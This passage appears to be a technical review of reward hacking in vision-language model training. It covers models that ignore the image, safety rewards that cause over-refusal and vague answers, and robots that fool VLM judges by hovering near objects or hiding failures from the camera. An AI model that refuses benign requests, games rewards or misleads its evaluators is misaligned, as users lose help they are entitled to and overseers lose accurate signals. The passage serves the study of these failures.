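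Before training, the model scored 43.0% with the original images, which is lower than either trained version scored without them. Gao and colleagues conclude that training produced "blind reasoners". The table shows that these benchmarks seldom require the image, but not how much training improved the model's ability to answer without it, because the table has no score for the untrained model without images. The closest comparison is a separate test in which hiding random patches of the image lowered the untrained model's average by 15.4 points. A blank image caused a much smaller drop after training, but a partly hidden diagram may mislead a model in ways that a blank image doesn't.

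Guessing also inflates the share of accuracy that survives without images. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for it with

blind retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On two benchmarks, an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 83% and 85% of its raw accuracy without images. After the correction, these figures fell to 27% and 66%, so the first benchmark depends on images much more than the second.

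Ye and colleagues also removed images during training to test where the gains came from. They trained copies of the 3B model on geometry questions, some with the real diagrams and some with plain gray images, and then tested every copy with the real diagrams. Training with real diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 points, and training with gray images raised it by 12.5, about half as much. For a 7B model, training with gray images produced 78% of the gain that real diagrams did. But when the 3B copies were tested without diagrams, none of them gained more than 5 points. The copies trained with gray images therefore still used diagrams at test time, even though their training included none.

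Longer training did reduce one visual skill. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on real diagrams for 400 steps in two runs, and its geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%. Over the same period, the share of matched image pairs in which it correctly found a named point and read its coordinate in both images fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

All of these experiments used single questions. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act over many steps in four environments. Reinforcement learning made the models' language layers give more weight to visual input, and the models got better at answering questions about what was in front of them. One likely reason is that an agent's instruction stays the same while the scene changes, so the text alone rarely determines the next action. Results from single questions may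 therefore overstate how often agents learn to ignore what they see.

### Rewarding evidence as well as answers

Gao and colleagues encourage the model to change its output when random patches of the image are hidden and to keep it the same when the image only has added noise. Across ten benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 69.7% accuracy with this method, up from 65.4% with GRPO. The method resembles Xu's penalty and has a similar loophole, because the output can change without being better informed by the image. They add a term that discourages highly random outputs, but it does not check whether the model read the image correctly.

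*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEARL, a method that checks more directly whether the model reads the image correctly. GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about each training image, such as how many objects it contains or what a label says. The model answers the checklist in five separate attempts. If every answer is wrong, the training program skips the main question. Otherwise, it multiplies the advantages on the main question by the average checklist score or by 0.5, whichever is lower. Correct checklist answers also earn a small separate reward.

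| Average over six benchmarks | Before training | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

For the 7B model, the checklist reward accounted for 1.6 points of the improvement over GRPO, and the skipping and weighting rules accounted for another 1.2. The rest came from other changes to training. On one benchmark, GRPO reduced reasoning errors but barely changed errors in reading the image, while PEARL reduced both.

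The gate is easy to pass. With four checklist questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer out of 20 gives an average of 0.05, which is enough for the main question to go ahead. A model that gets half the checklist right receives the same weight as one that gets all of it right. More importantly, PEARL multiplies the advantage of every attempt at the main question by the same number, so a correct guess gets as much credit as a correct answer based on the diagram. PEARL therefore trains the model to read images but doesn't test whether it used what it read. Some checklist questions may not need the image either, since the guidelines allow facts stated in the original question. Running the checklist without images would show how many.

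*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Vision-SR1, which ties the visual check more closely to the model's response. The model first writes a description of the image, then its reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, the same model receives only the question and the description. If it answers correctly, the description earns a visual reward. The training program calculates separate advantages for the two passes and weights them equally. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 41.5% over seven benchmarks before training, 50.7% after training on answers alone and 52.2% with Vision-SR1.

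Li and colleagues measured shortcuts by counting responses with a correct final answer but a description from which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not work out that answer. The visual reward lowered the average rate only from 10.1% to 9.8% for the 7B model and from 10.4% to 9.4% for the 3B model. For the 7B model, the rate rose on three of the seven benchmarks, including from 10.8% to 13.4% on one that uses photographs of real scenes. The unweighted mean of that model's seven rates is about 8.7% with or without the visual reward. The gain in accuracy is therefore much clearer than any reduction in shortcuts.

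The model can earn the visual reward through several shortcuts. Its description can state the answer or include an invented detail that leads to it. If the question can be answered from its text alone, even an empty description can earn the reward. Requiring the second pass to succeed with the description and fail without it would prevent only the last of these shortcuts. Gemini's check has the same weaknesses, so the measured rates may miss many shortcuts. Still, a description is harder to fake than the keywords used in some rewards that need less compute.

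### Questions that require the image

Ye and colleagues kept the ordinary reward for correct answers and format but changed the questions. Their images show labelled points on a grid, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Many images come in pairs with the same question but different correct answers, so no fixed guess can be right for both. Training raised a 7B model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on new scenes with more points than any training scene. Accuracy was zero when gray images replaced the test scenes, and training on gray images produced almost no gain.

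In another version, Ye and colleagues kept the training images but added captions that let the model work out the answers without using the images. The model still earned nearly all the available reward, but after 30 steps its accuracy from images alone had risen by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 when it trained without the captions.

Training on the artificial scenes alone also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When artificial scenes made up one third of the training mixture, ordinary accuracy was 51.9% and the model still achieved over 80% of the gain in finding points. It is not yet clear how well the approach works with photographs, where it is harder to confirm that answering a question requires the image.

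The noodle robot's designers could try it by photographing each kitchen twice, once with the burner on and once with it off. Always answering "yes" would then be right only half the time, so the robot would earn more reward by reading the light, even early on, when it reads the light unreliably.

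## What happens when a model learns to answer or refuse from a cheap safety reward?

A model that decides which requests are safe can err by helping with a dangerous one or refusing a harmless one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) calls the second error over-refusal and describes it as a frequent side effect of safety training. In July 2026, Yao and colleagues tested whether cheap automatic rewards produce this error and others like it in VLMs. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images.

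The questions came from public safety benchmarks. A larger Qwen model rated the risk of each one. Questions with no risk were labeled benign, those with high risk were labeled risky, and the rest were labeled ambiguous. The clean training set has 415 benign and 234 risky questions, and the clean test set has 239 benign and 81 risky. A second version adds 260 ambiguous questions to the training set and 182 to the test set. Each model first learned from 2,439 example responses, 88% of them to benign questions, and then trained with GRPO using eight responses per question.

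### What the rewards count

The outcome-only reward checks whether the model refused and compares that with the risk label. The answer-aware reward uses somewhat different scores for the same check.

| Question | Response | Outcome-only score | Answer-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Answers | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Benign | Refuses | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Risky | Answers | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Risky | Refuses | +3.0 | +2.0 |
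| Ambiguous | Answers | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | Refuses | +2.0 | −0.2 |

A response counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "unable to". A harmless answer about a child who is unable to reach a shelf therefore counts as a refusal, and so do dangerous instructions that begin with "I'm sorry". Both rewards also deduct 0.01 per word, add 0.1 if the response is longer than five words, and deduct 0.3 for heavy repetition.

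The answer-aware reward halves the score in the table and adds 3√c, where c is the share of the words in a reference response that also appear in the model's response. It does not use the image. An evidence-aware reward adds a check of the response against a list of things in the image.

### How refusal can spread to harmless requests

The outcome-only reward pays for answering benign questions, so a model that always recognised them would have no reason to refuse. But suppose someone shows the noodle robot a kitchen knife and asks how to sharpen it. If p is the probability, given what the robot can make out, that the question has a risky label, the expected scores are

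- 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5 for refusing
- −3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p for answering

Refusing has the higher expected score once p exceeds one third. The deduction for length lowers this threshold to 23% if an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10. In the clean training set, 36% of questions are risky, so a model that could not tell risky questions from safe ones would score higher by refusing everything than by answering everything.

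Yao and colleagues attribute over-refusal to this asymmetry, in which refusing gains 6 points on a risky question but loses only 3 on a benign one. However, in standard GRPO the scale of a group's rewards does not affect the advantages, as *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) also notes. All eight responses in a group share a risk label, so this removes much of the asymmetry. If two of the eight refuse and lengths are equal, each refusal has an advantage of +1.73 on a risky question and −1.73 on a benign one. If a model cannot tell the questions apart, whether it learns to refuse then depends on what share of training questions favours refusal. That share is 36% in the clean set and 56% in the ambiguous set, where risky and ambiguous questions both favour it.

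Refusals can still spread under GRPO. Training on risky questions makes refusal phrases more probable, and since the same parameters handle every question, some of that increase probably carries over to benign questions that look similar. Training corrects this only when a response to a benign question is a refusal. If the model refuses a benign question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no refusal to penalize. This explanation follows from the scoring rules, but the experiments did not test it directly.

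The outcome-only reward also encourages vague answers. The table compares three invented responses to a benign question.

| Response | Share of reference words | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer, 60 words | 25% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Vague answer, 6 words | 1% | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| Refusal, 8 words | 1% | −1.48 | −0.43 |

The outcome-only reward is highest for the vague answer because it is short. If half the group gives the vague answer and half gives the useful one, the vague answers get an advantage of +1 and the useful ones −1, as large as if half the group had refused. The answer-aware reward is highest for the useful answer. Its scores for refusing and answering raise the refusal threshold only from 33% to 36%, before length and word matching are included. Much of its benefit may therefore come from discouraging vague answers.

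Over-refusal counts as reward hacking when a policy that refuses too often earns more reward overall, even though it loses points each time it refuses a benign question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also lists overly cautious replies among its examples of reward hacking in text-only models.

### Results by model size

The oracle, Qwen3-VL-235B, labelled the following shares of responses to the clean test set as hacking.

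| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Under the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's rate amounts to about 136 of 320 responses. If all 136 were responses to benign questions, the model failed 57% of the benign questions. The proxy reward rose during training while the oracle's average score fell by 0.98 points on its 10-point scale.

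Larger models hacked less, but nearly all the improvement came between 2B and 8B. Under the outcome-only reward, the difference between 8B and 32B was less than three questions. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger networks often exploited a flawed reward more. A larger VLM can probably tell risky images from harmless ones more reliably, so it has less reason to refuse when unsure. It may also have given fewer generic answers before reinforcement learning began, so the trend does not show how much size reduces hacking during training.

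The low hacking rate at 32B understates how many responses got worse. Under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of that model's responses scored worse than its starting model's responses to the same questions, but the oracle labelled only 18.3% as hacking. At least 36.6% therefore got worse without being labelled as hacking. Some of these declines may be random variation between two responses, but the pattern also fits the incentive to shorten answers, because an answer can lose useful detail without becoming a refusal or an empty template. Comparing answer lengths before and after training would be a simple way to check this.

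With the answer-aware reward, the oracle's average score rose by 0.21 points at 2B, 0.48 at 4B, 0.01 at 8B and 0.22 at 32B. But 40.0% of individual responses got worse at 2B, 35.3% at 4B, 41.7% at 8B and 26.4% at 32B, which was the lowest share for any combination of size and reward.

Yao and colleagues also trained the 2B model on chart questions, rewarding only format. The reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold, and the oracle's average score fell. This supports the general finding outside safety questions, despite the small gain in accuracy.

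### Are ambiguous questions the problem?

Hacking rates were higher when the training and test sets included ambiguous questions.

| Reward and model | Clean sets | Sets with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, 2B | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Outcome-only, 4B | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| Answer-aware, 2B | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Answer-aware, 4B | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| Answer-aware, 8B | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Answer-aware, 32B | 11.9% | 15.8% |
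| Evidence-aware, 2B | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Yao and colleagues blame the reward design rather than the difficulty of the data. The outcome-only reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous question than for answering it. But the answer-aware reward favours answering, and the 2B model's hacking rate still rose by 5.1 points with it, compared with 5.5 with the outcome-only reward. The incentive to refuse therefore cannot explain the whole increase. The ambiguous questions may be harder, or the oracle may count cautious refusals of them as failures.

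The comparison also changes both the training and the test questions. If the 2B model's outcome-only rate on clear-cut questions stayed at 42.6%, its rate on the ambiguous ones must have been about 58%. But training on ambiguous questions may also have made the model worse on clear-cut ones. Testing both versions of each model on both test sets would separate these effects.

Training on ambiguous prompts can also reduce refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) mixes them into the training of text-only models for this purpose, while aiming to maintain safety. It rewards the model on those prompts for how well it completes the task, so a refusal earns little.

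### Paying for one exact refusal

To compare training algorithms, Yao and colleagues used an extreme reward that ignores both the image and the risk label. The exact phrase "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earns 5 points. Any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earns 1 point, and everything else earns −1. Responses also lose 0.5 points for every five words beyond 15, so an ordinary 60-word answer earns −5.5. The best policy under this reward is to give the same refusal to every question.

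Models with 2B, 4B and 8B parameters were trained on 500 questions and tested on another 500. Across the three sizes, hacking rates were 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). DAPO's rate was 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B, about the same as RLOO's for the smallest model and slightly lower than GRPO's for the largest. RLOO also did the most damage on benign questions, where 86.1% of the 8B model's responses got worse, compared with 73.9% for DAPO.

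RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the difference from GRPO should be only modest at reasonable group sizes. Yao and colleagues propose that GRPO's normalisation dilutes the extreme reward, while RLOO passes it on efficiently. If one of eight short responses is the exact phrase and the others earn −1, the phrase's advantage is +2.65 under GRPO and +6 under RLOO, which is consistent with their explanation.

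But this dilution depends on the scale of the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage would still be +2.65 under GRPO but only +1 under RLOO. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the general rule for such rewards. When a share ρ of responses succeeds, RLOO weights the update by ρ(1 − ρ) and GRPO by √(ρ(1 − ρ)). GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to rare successes, including rare hacks.

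The RLOO and GRPO runs differed in more than the baseline. The RLOO runs included the penalty for drifting from the starting model in the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, according to ModelScope's documentation for swift, the training framework used in these experiments. Either difference could have contributed to RLOO's result.

The explanation for DAPO is weaker. Yao and colleagues credit its "decoupled clipping", which sets separate limits on how far training can raise or lower a token's probability in one update. They suggest that this lets larger models keep their responses diverse. But the settings they list include DAPO's loss type and only one limit, 0.2. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a similar framework, lists the loss type and the second limit (0.28 in the original DAPO) as separate settings. If swift works the same way, these runs changed how the loss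 averages over tokens but did not use decoupled clipping.

That change in averaging might matter by itself. GRPO averages over each response first, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) argues that this favours short responses. In its text-only experiments, GRPO led to minimal answers, sometimes without any reasoning, particularly when the penalty for drift was small. A tendency towards short responses could make an eight-word refusal more common under GRPO, and DAPO's averaging could limit this effect. This would fit DAPO's results at 8B but does not explain why DAPO did so much worse than GRPO at 2B.

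A low hacking rate in this test may also just mean slow learning. RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, and here a higher reward means more refusals. Comparing the algorithms at the same reward would be more informative. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), a study of text-only agents, RLOO also earned more reward than GRPO, possibly because it moved further from the starting policy. That would be an advantage if the reward were a good one.

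Models trained with GRPO can hack a reward almost completely, although Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against a faulty verifier. Across five random seeds, the average share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Do unreliable visual checks do harm?

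For the evidence-aware reward, a Qwen model listed the objects, people and actions in each training image, with about 19 entries per image. A response gains up to 0.75 for mentioning these entries and loses up to 1.6 for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response. Naming five of 19 single-word entries gains about 0.38 and loses only 0.05 for the added length, whether or not they are relevant to the question.

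This keyword check produced a higher hacking rate than the answer-aware reward at every model size. On the 320 clean test questions, the rate was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher, a difference of about 7 to 11 questions. On the larger test set with ambiguous questions, the 2B model's rate was 6.1 points higher. The effect is plausibly real because the rate was higher at every model size, but it is small on the clean questions.

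Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to keyword stuffing. The deduction for unlisted words is another possible explanation. If the robot correctly recommends a whetstone and neither the reference nor the list mentions one, the reward counts that word as a hallucination. A response loses 0.8 if half its content words are missing from both, which is more than it could gain by naming every object in the image. The reward may therefore have discouraged specific, correct answers. Training with each of the two terms alone would show which one caused the increase.

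For chart questions, they replaced the keyword check with a VLM judge that decides whether a response's claims match the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the verifier's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps, but the task changed along with the verifier, so the results don't isolate the verifier's effect.

| Visual check added | Safety questions, 2B | Chart questions |
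|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 25.5% → 27.7% | Not tested |
| VLM judge | Not tested | 10.0% → 8.5% |

Visual evidence may simply be more useful for charts, where the answer usually depends on a value in the image. The oracle was also the same model as the judge that gave the training reward, so the policy may have learned to satisfy that model's standards. This would lower the measured hacking rate even if the answers were no better.

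Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* by keeping the training data and starting model fixed. On 273 difficult pairs of answers, a rule-based verifier agreed with human labels 67.0% of the time, an ordinary language-model judge 79.1%, and a judge that followed a fixed step-by-step procedure 91.9%. They then trained a 7B VLM with each of the two judges. The model trained with the ordinary judge learned to exploit it and scored lower on eight of nine benchmarks, by 1.8 points on average across all nine. This supports the view that verifier reliability matters and shows that using a model as the judge does not make a reward reliable. However, both judges scored final answers, so the comparison provides little information about checks on visual evidence.

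Yao and colleagues recommend either a VLM judge or a gate like the perception checklist in Zhang and colleagues' PEARL, although that checklist is easy to pass.

### A judge from the same family

In these experiments, the policies, the oracle and the model that assigned the risk labels were all Qwen models. Evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family is mixed. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues had 12 multimodal models score one another's image captions. All 12 favoured their own captions, and models built on Qwen favoured each other in nine of 12 pairings. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text-only Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were.

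A constant preference for Qwen would cancel out when the oracle compares a model before and after training, but a preference for a particular style might not. Han's study suggests that ordinary errors could matter as much as favouritism. In a small check on a different task, one person labelled 200 responses and disagreed with 46% of the "harmful" labels from an image-reading Qwen judge and 19% of those from a text-only Qwen judge.

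### A safety reward with little over-refusal

Han trained the same 2B Qwen3-VL model with a different safety reward and found little over-refusal. A scorer reads each response and estimates three probabilities: that it gives harmful help, that it refuses, and that it usefully addresses the request. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the probability of harmful help. On benign prompts, it is

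0.65 × P(useful) + 0.35 × (1 − P(refusal))

A vague answer therefore earns less than a useful one. Kim and Kumar do something similar with text-only models. They mix in harmless prompts and reward helpful answers to them so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

Before training, Han's model gave harmful help on 17.1% of adversarial prompts and refused 3% of 100 harmless requests chosen because they look risky. After standard GRPO, these rates fell to 8.9% and 1.3%, averaged over three runs. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests lowered harmful help to 5.0% but raised refusals of the harmless requests to 25%.

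Han also set limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. The training program raises the penalty for either failure while the scorer's average estimate is above the limit. If the scorer overstates a rate, the penalty settles only when the true rate is below the limit by the same amount. The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the true refusal rate would have had to fall to −6%, which is impossible. The penalty for refusing therefore kept rising even though the model rarely refused harmless requests.

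Correcting the scorer's average with a few hundred labelled responses solved this problem. Harmful help fell from 7.6% to 4.8%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. These runs normalised each reward separately before weighting it. The corrected limits made no improvement under standard GRPO, which cancels the penalty's weight, and harmful help was 10.2%.

Han's judge sorted responses only into refusals, safe answers and harmful answers, so a model that learned to give shorter, vaguer answers to harmless requests would still have scored well on this test.

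## What goes wrong when a vision-language model rewards a robot?

A real kitchen has no program state to check, so robot developers often have a VLM supply the reward from camera images. Some robots trained this way earned high rewards without doing the task. Others got better at the task but also made one particular mistake more often.

### Three ways to turn images into a reward

Image-text similarity compares the camera image with descriptions of several goals. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, built such a reward from CLIP. If f(o) is CLIP's vector for image o and g(l) is its vector for description l, the estimated probability that the agent has reached goal l is

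p(o, l) = exp(f(o)·g(l)/τ) / Σ exp(f(o)·g(l′)/τ)

The sum runs over a fixed list of goals that includes l, and a lower temperature τ gives the best match more weight. The reward is 1 if p is above a threshold β and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an image of served noodles has a similarity of 0.30 to "a bowl of noodles on the table", 0.26 to "an empty table" and 0.24 to "a pot on a stove". With τ at 0.01, p is 0.98. If a lit burner in the background lowered the first similarity to 0.295, p would still be 0.97. Almost any threshold on p would therefore reward both scenes.

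A binary success judgment asks a VLM whether the robot completed the task. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes":

R = 1 if P("yes" | video, instruction) > α, and 0 otherwise

Raising the threshold α reduces false positives but also rejects more real successes, and it does little to prevent confident mistakes. If the judge wrongly assigns a 95% probability to a bowl being on the table when the robot's arm is hiding it from view, a threshold of 0.9 still counts the attempt as a success. Guo and colleagues found their VLM too inaccurate to use until they fine-tuned it on labelled robot attempts.

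For a dense progress estimate, made at every step, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to watch the video, write out its reasoning and estimate progress pₜ on a scale from −100 to 100. The reward at time t is

rₜ = ψ × clip(pₜ, −c, c)

where ψ scales the reward and clip keeps the estimate between −c and c. The robot receives the estimate itself at each step, and not the change since the previous step, so a state that the model overrates keeps paying for as long as the robot stays there. If c is 100, a robot that hovers for 40 steps at an estimate of 60 earns 2,400ψ. One that spends 30 steps at 10 and then 10 steps at 100 earns only 1,300ψ.

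### An early result without reward hacking

Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift or move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on emulated Android phones. The agents learned only from the CLIP reward, while the simulator recorded the true reward. Both rewards rose together, with a steady gap between them. The researchers looked for reward hacking, where the true reward falls as the CLIP reward rises, and did not see it within their training budget. Enlarging the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made its rewards more accurate and improved the agents' performance.

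The set-up probably helped, because an episode ended as soon as the VLM reported success, so an agent could not collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly. With goals such as opening an app, a result that looks right is also rarely wrong. The amount of training matters too, because optimizing a proxy can improve outcomes at first and worsen them later, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system.

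### High reward and no success in nut assembly

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, had a Qwen3-VL model judge a simulated robot at every step as it learned to put a nut on a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

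Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before the robot starts training:

1. The researchers collect a few successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation, and cut each into clips that start at the beginning and stop at different points. A clip counts as a failure if it stops before the task is complete.
2. A second VLM reads the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new instruction.
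3. The new instruction replaces the old one if it has a higher value of TNR + 0.01 × TPR, where TNR is the share of failures that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of successes that it passes.
4. After ten separate searches of 100 steps each, the best instruction becomes the fixed instruction for training.

| Task | Successes passed, before → after | Failures passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
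| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Move a can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The original nut judge had a false-positive rate of 5.3% but passed only 0.6% of real successes, so on these clips an unfinished attempt was about nine times as likely to earn the reward as a finished one. It is hard to evaluate a reward by its false-positive rate without also knowing its true-positive rate.

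The small weight on successes creates a trivial solution, which is an instruction that makes the judge reject everything. It scores 1.00 because the judge makes no false positives, and a perfect instruction scores only 1.01, but the robot has nothing to learn from. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers after reaching such an instruction, so they ran several searches with two different VLMs. The original stick-pulling instruction was already a trivial solution on these clips. The final square-nut instruction is close to one, with a score of 1.0007. It eliminated a 1.4% false-positive rate but lost four fifths of the successes the judge had recognised before.

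Robots nevertheless learned better with the new instructions. Success rates rose by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. A physical robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-written reward, and after about 100 episodes its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The hand-written reward was also the measure of true success, but it checked only the gripper's position, so a robot that had dropped the lid could have passed.

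The false-positive rates of zero are limited evidence that the rewards are reliable, because they come from the same clips used to select the instructions. Every failure among those clips is the first part of a success, and none shows a dropped can or the wrong object. Some instructions also fit the recordings better than the task. For the task of closing a box with its cover, two of the three instructions require the robot to lift the closed box off the table. Another instruction describes a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that such descriptions can work because they match how the VLM perceives the scene. Robots did learn from them, but a person reading them may misjudge what the reward favours.

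### Learning from a model's scores alone

Schroeder and colleagues tested models that reward robots on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a physical robot. The robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations or true rewards. They reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks when SOLE-R1 gave the rewards, on 7 when GPT-5 did, and on 5 when Gemini did. SOLE-R1 is Schroeder and colleagues' own model, and each physical result comes from a single run. GPT-5 and the Gemini models they used are no longer current.

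For each task, perceived success is the highest progress that the rewarder reported, and true success is the highest true reward that the robot achieved. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, most failures combined high perceived success with low true success, which is reward hacking. Most failures under SOLE-R1 were low on both measures. In these cases, its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from, and robots hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle. This kind of failure is safer because developers can see from the reward that training has not worked.

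However, both measures use the best moment of an attempt, so one misjudged frame can make perceived success high, and a bowl that the robot serves and then drops can still count towards true success.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause.

| Main error by the rewarder | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
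| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked nearly finished | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The 100 rollouts are the total across all the rewarders, so small differences between columns mean little. The large difference in imagined successes fits the split between the two kinds of failure.

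### Hidden objects, brief events and near misses

GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Robots learned to move the camera or the objects into positions that produced these mistakes. A camera on the robot's wrist makes this easier because every arm movement also changes the view.

Hiding the decisive part of the scene worsened the judgments of nearly all the evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. The five evaluators that accept each camera as a separate input all did better with a poor main view and two other views than with a good main view alone. But switching the main camera changed their predicted direction of progress more often than rerunning the same input did.

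A judge that receives only a few frames can miss brief events. The judge in Demo2Reward receives five frames per attempt, or roughly one every 25 steps in a 100-step attempt. An event that lasts ten steps then has about a 40% chance of appearing in any frame. As a result, the robot may get no reward for a button press it made, or may keep its reward after knocking a child's arm.

Near misses are a problem even for a judge that follows its instructions perfectly. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, grade the end of each attempt on this scale:

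| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 5 | Meets every requirement |
| 4 | Misses one minor requirement |
| 3 | Good progress, but violates a major requirement or several requirements |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 1 | No relevant change |

In one example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot gets partial credit when scored against the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. On this scale, a robot that cooks noodles but leaves the stove on could get a 4 if the judge treats turning off the stove as a minor requirement, or a 5 if the instruction doesn't mention the stove.

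The grades are also often wrong. Across 2,831 test episodes with human-checked labels, the average error was 0.67 points for RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The error varied widely between collections of robot videos. GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.28 points on one collection and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward was off by 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. These averages don't distinguish failures graded too high from successes graded too low.

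Lee and colleagues then trained a physical robot on two tasks with different sources of reward and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Toy moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The robot trained with the more accurate judge performed better, as in the simulations. The table reports only successes, so it doesn't show whether the failed attempts became more harmful.

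### Training the judge on failed attempts

In successful demonstrations, a gripper is near a handle mainly when the handle is about to move. A model trained only on these demonstrations can therefore learn to treat nearness as progress. To prevent this, Schroeder and colleagues added failed and clumsy attempts to the training data, made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. They also played parts of real videos backwards.

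Removing the attempts with random actions but keeping the reversed videos substantially increased reward hacking. Robots earned reward by hovering near objects, lining them up without finishing the task, or hiding the failure from the camera. Reversed videos are a poor substitute for real failures because, as Liang and colleagues point out, a reversed demonstration never shows a dropped object falling. Removing SOLE-R1's written reasoning, by contrast, mainly made the reward too weak to learn from.

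*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) also found that a judge's accuracy at telling successes from failures dropped by 26% when it was trained only on successes. Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. Without these examples, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The error barely changed on the one type of robot whose real failures were still in the training data, but those failures did not teach the model to recognise failures on other robots.

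A vision-language model trained on examples of failure can still reward the wrong behavior. RoboReward was trained on many videos paired with the wrong instruction, but it still rewards robots for acting on the wrong object.

### The right action on the wrong object

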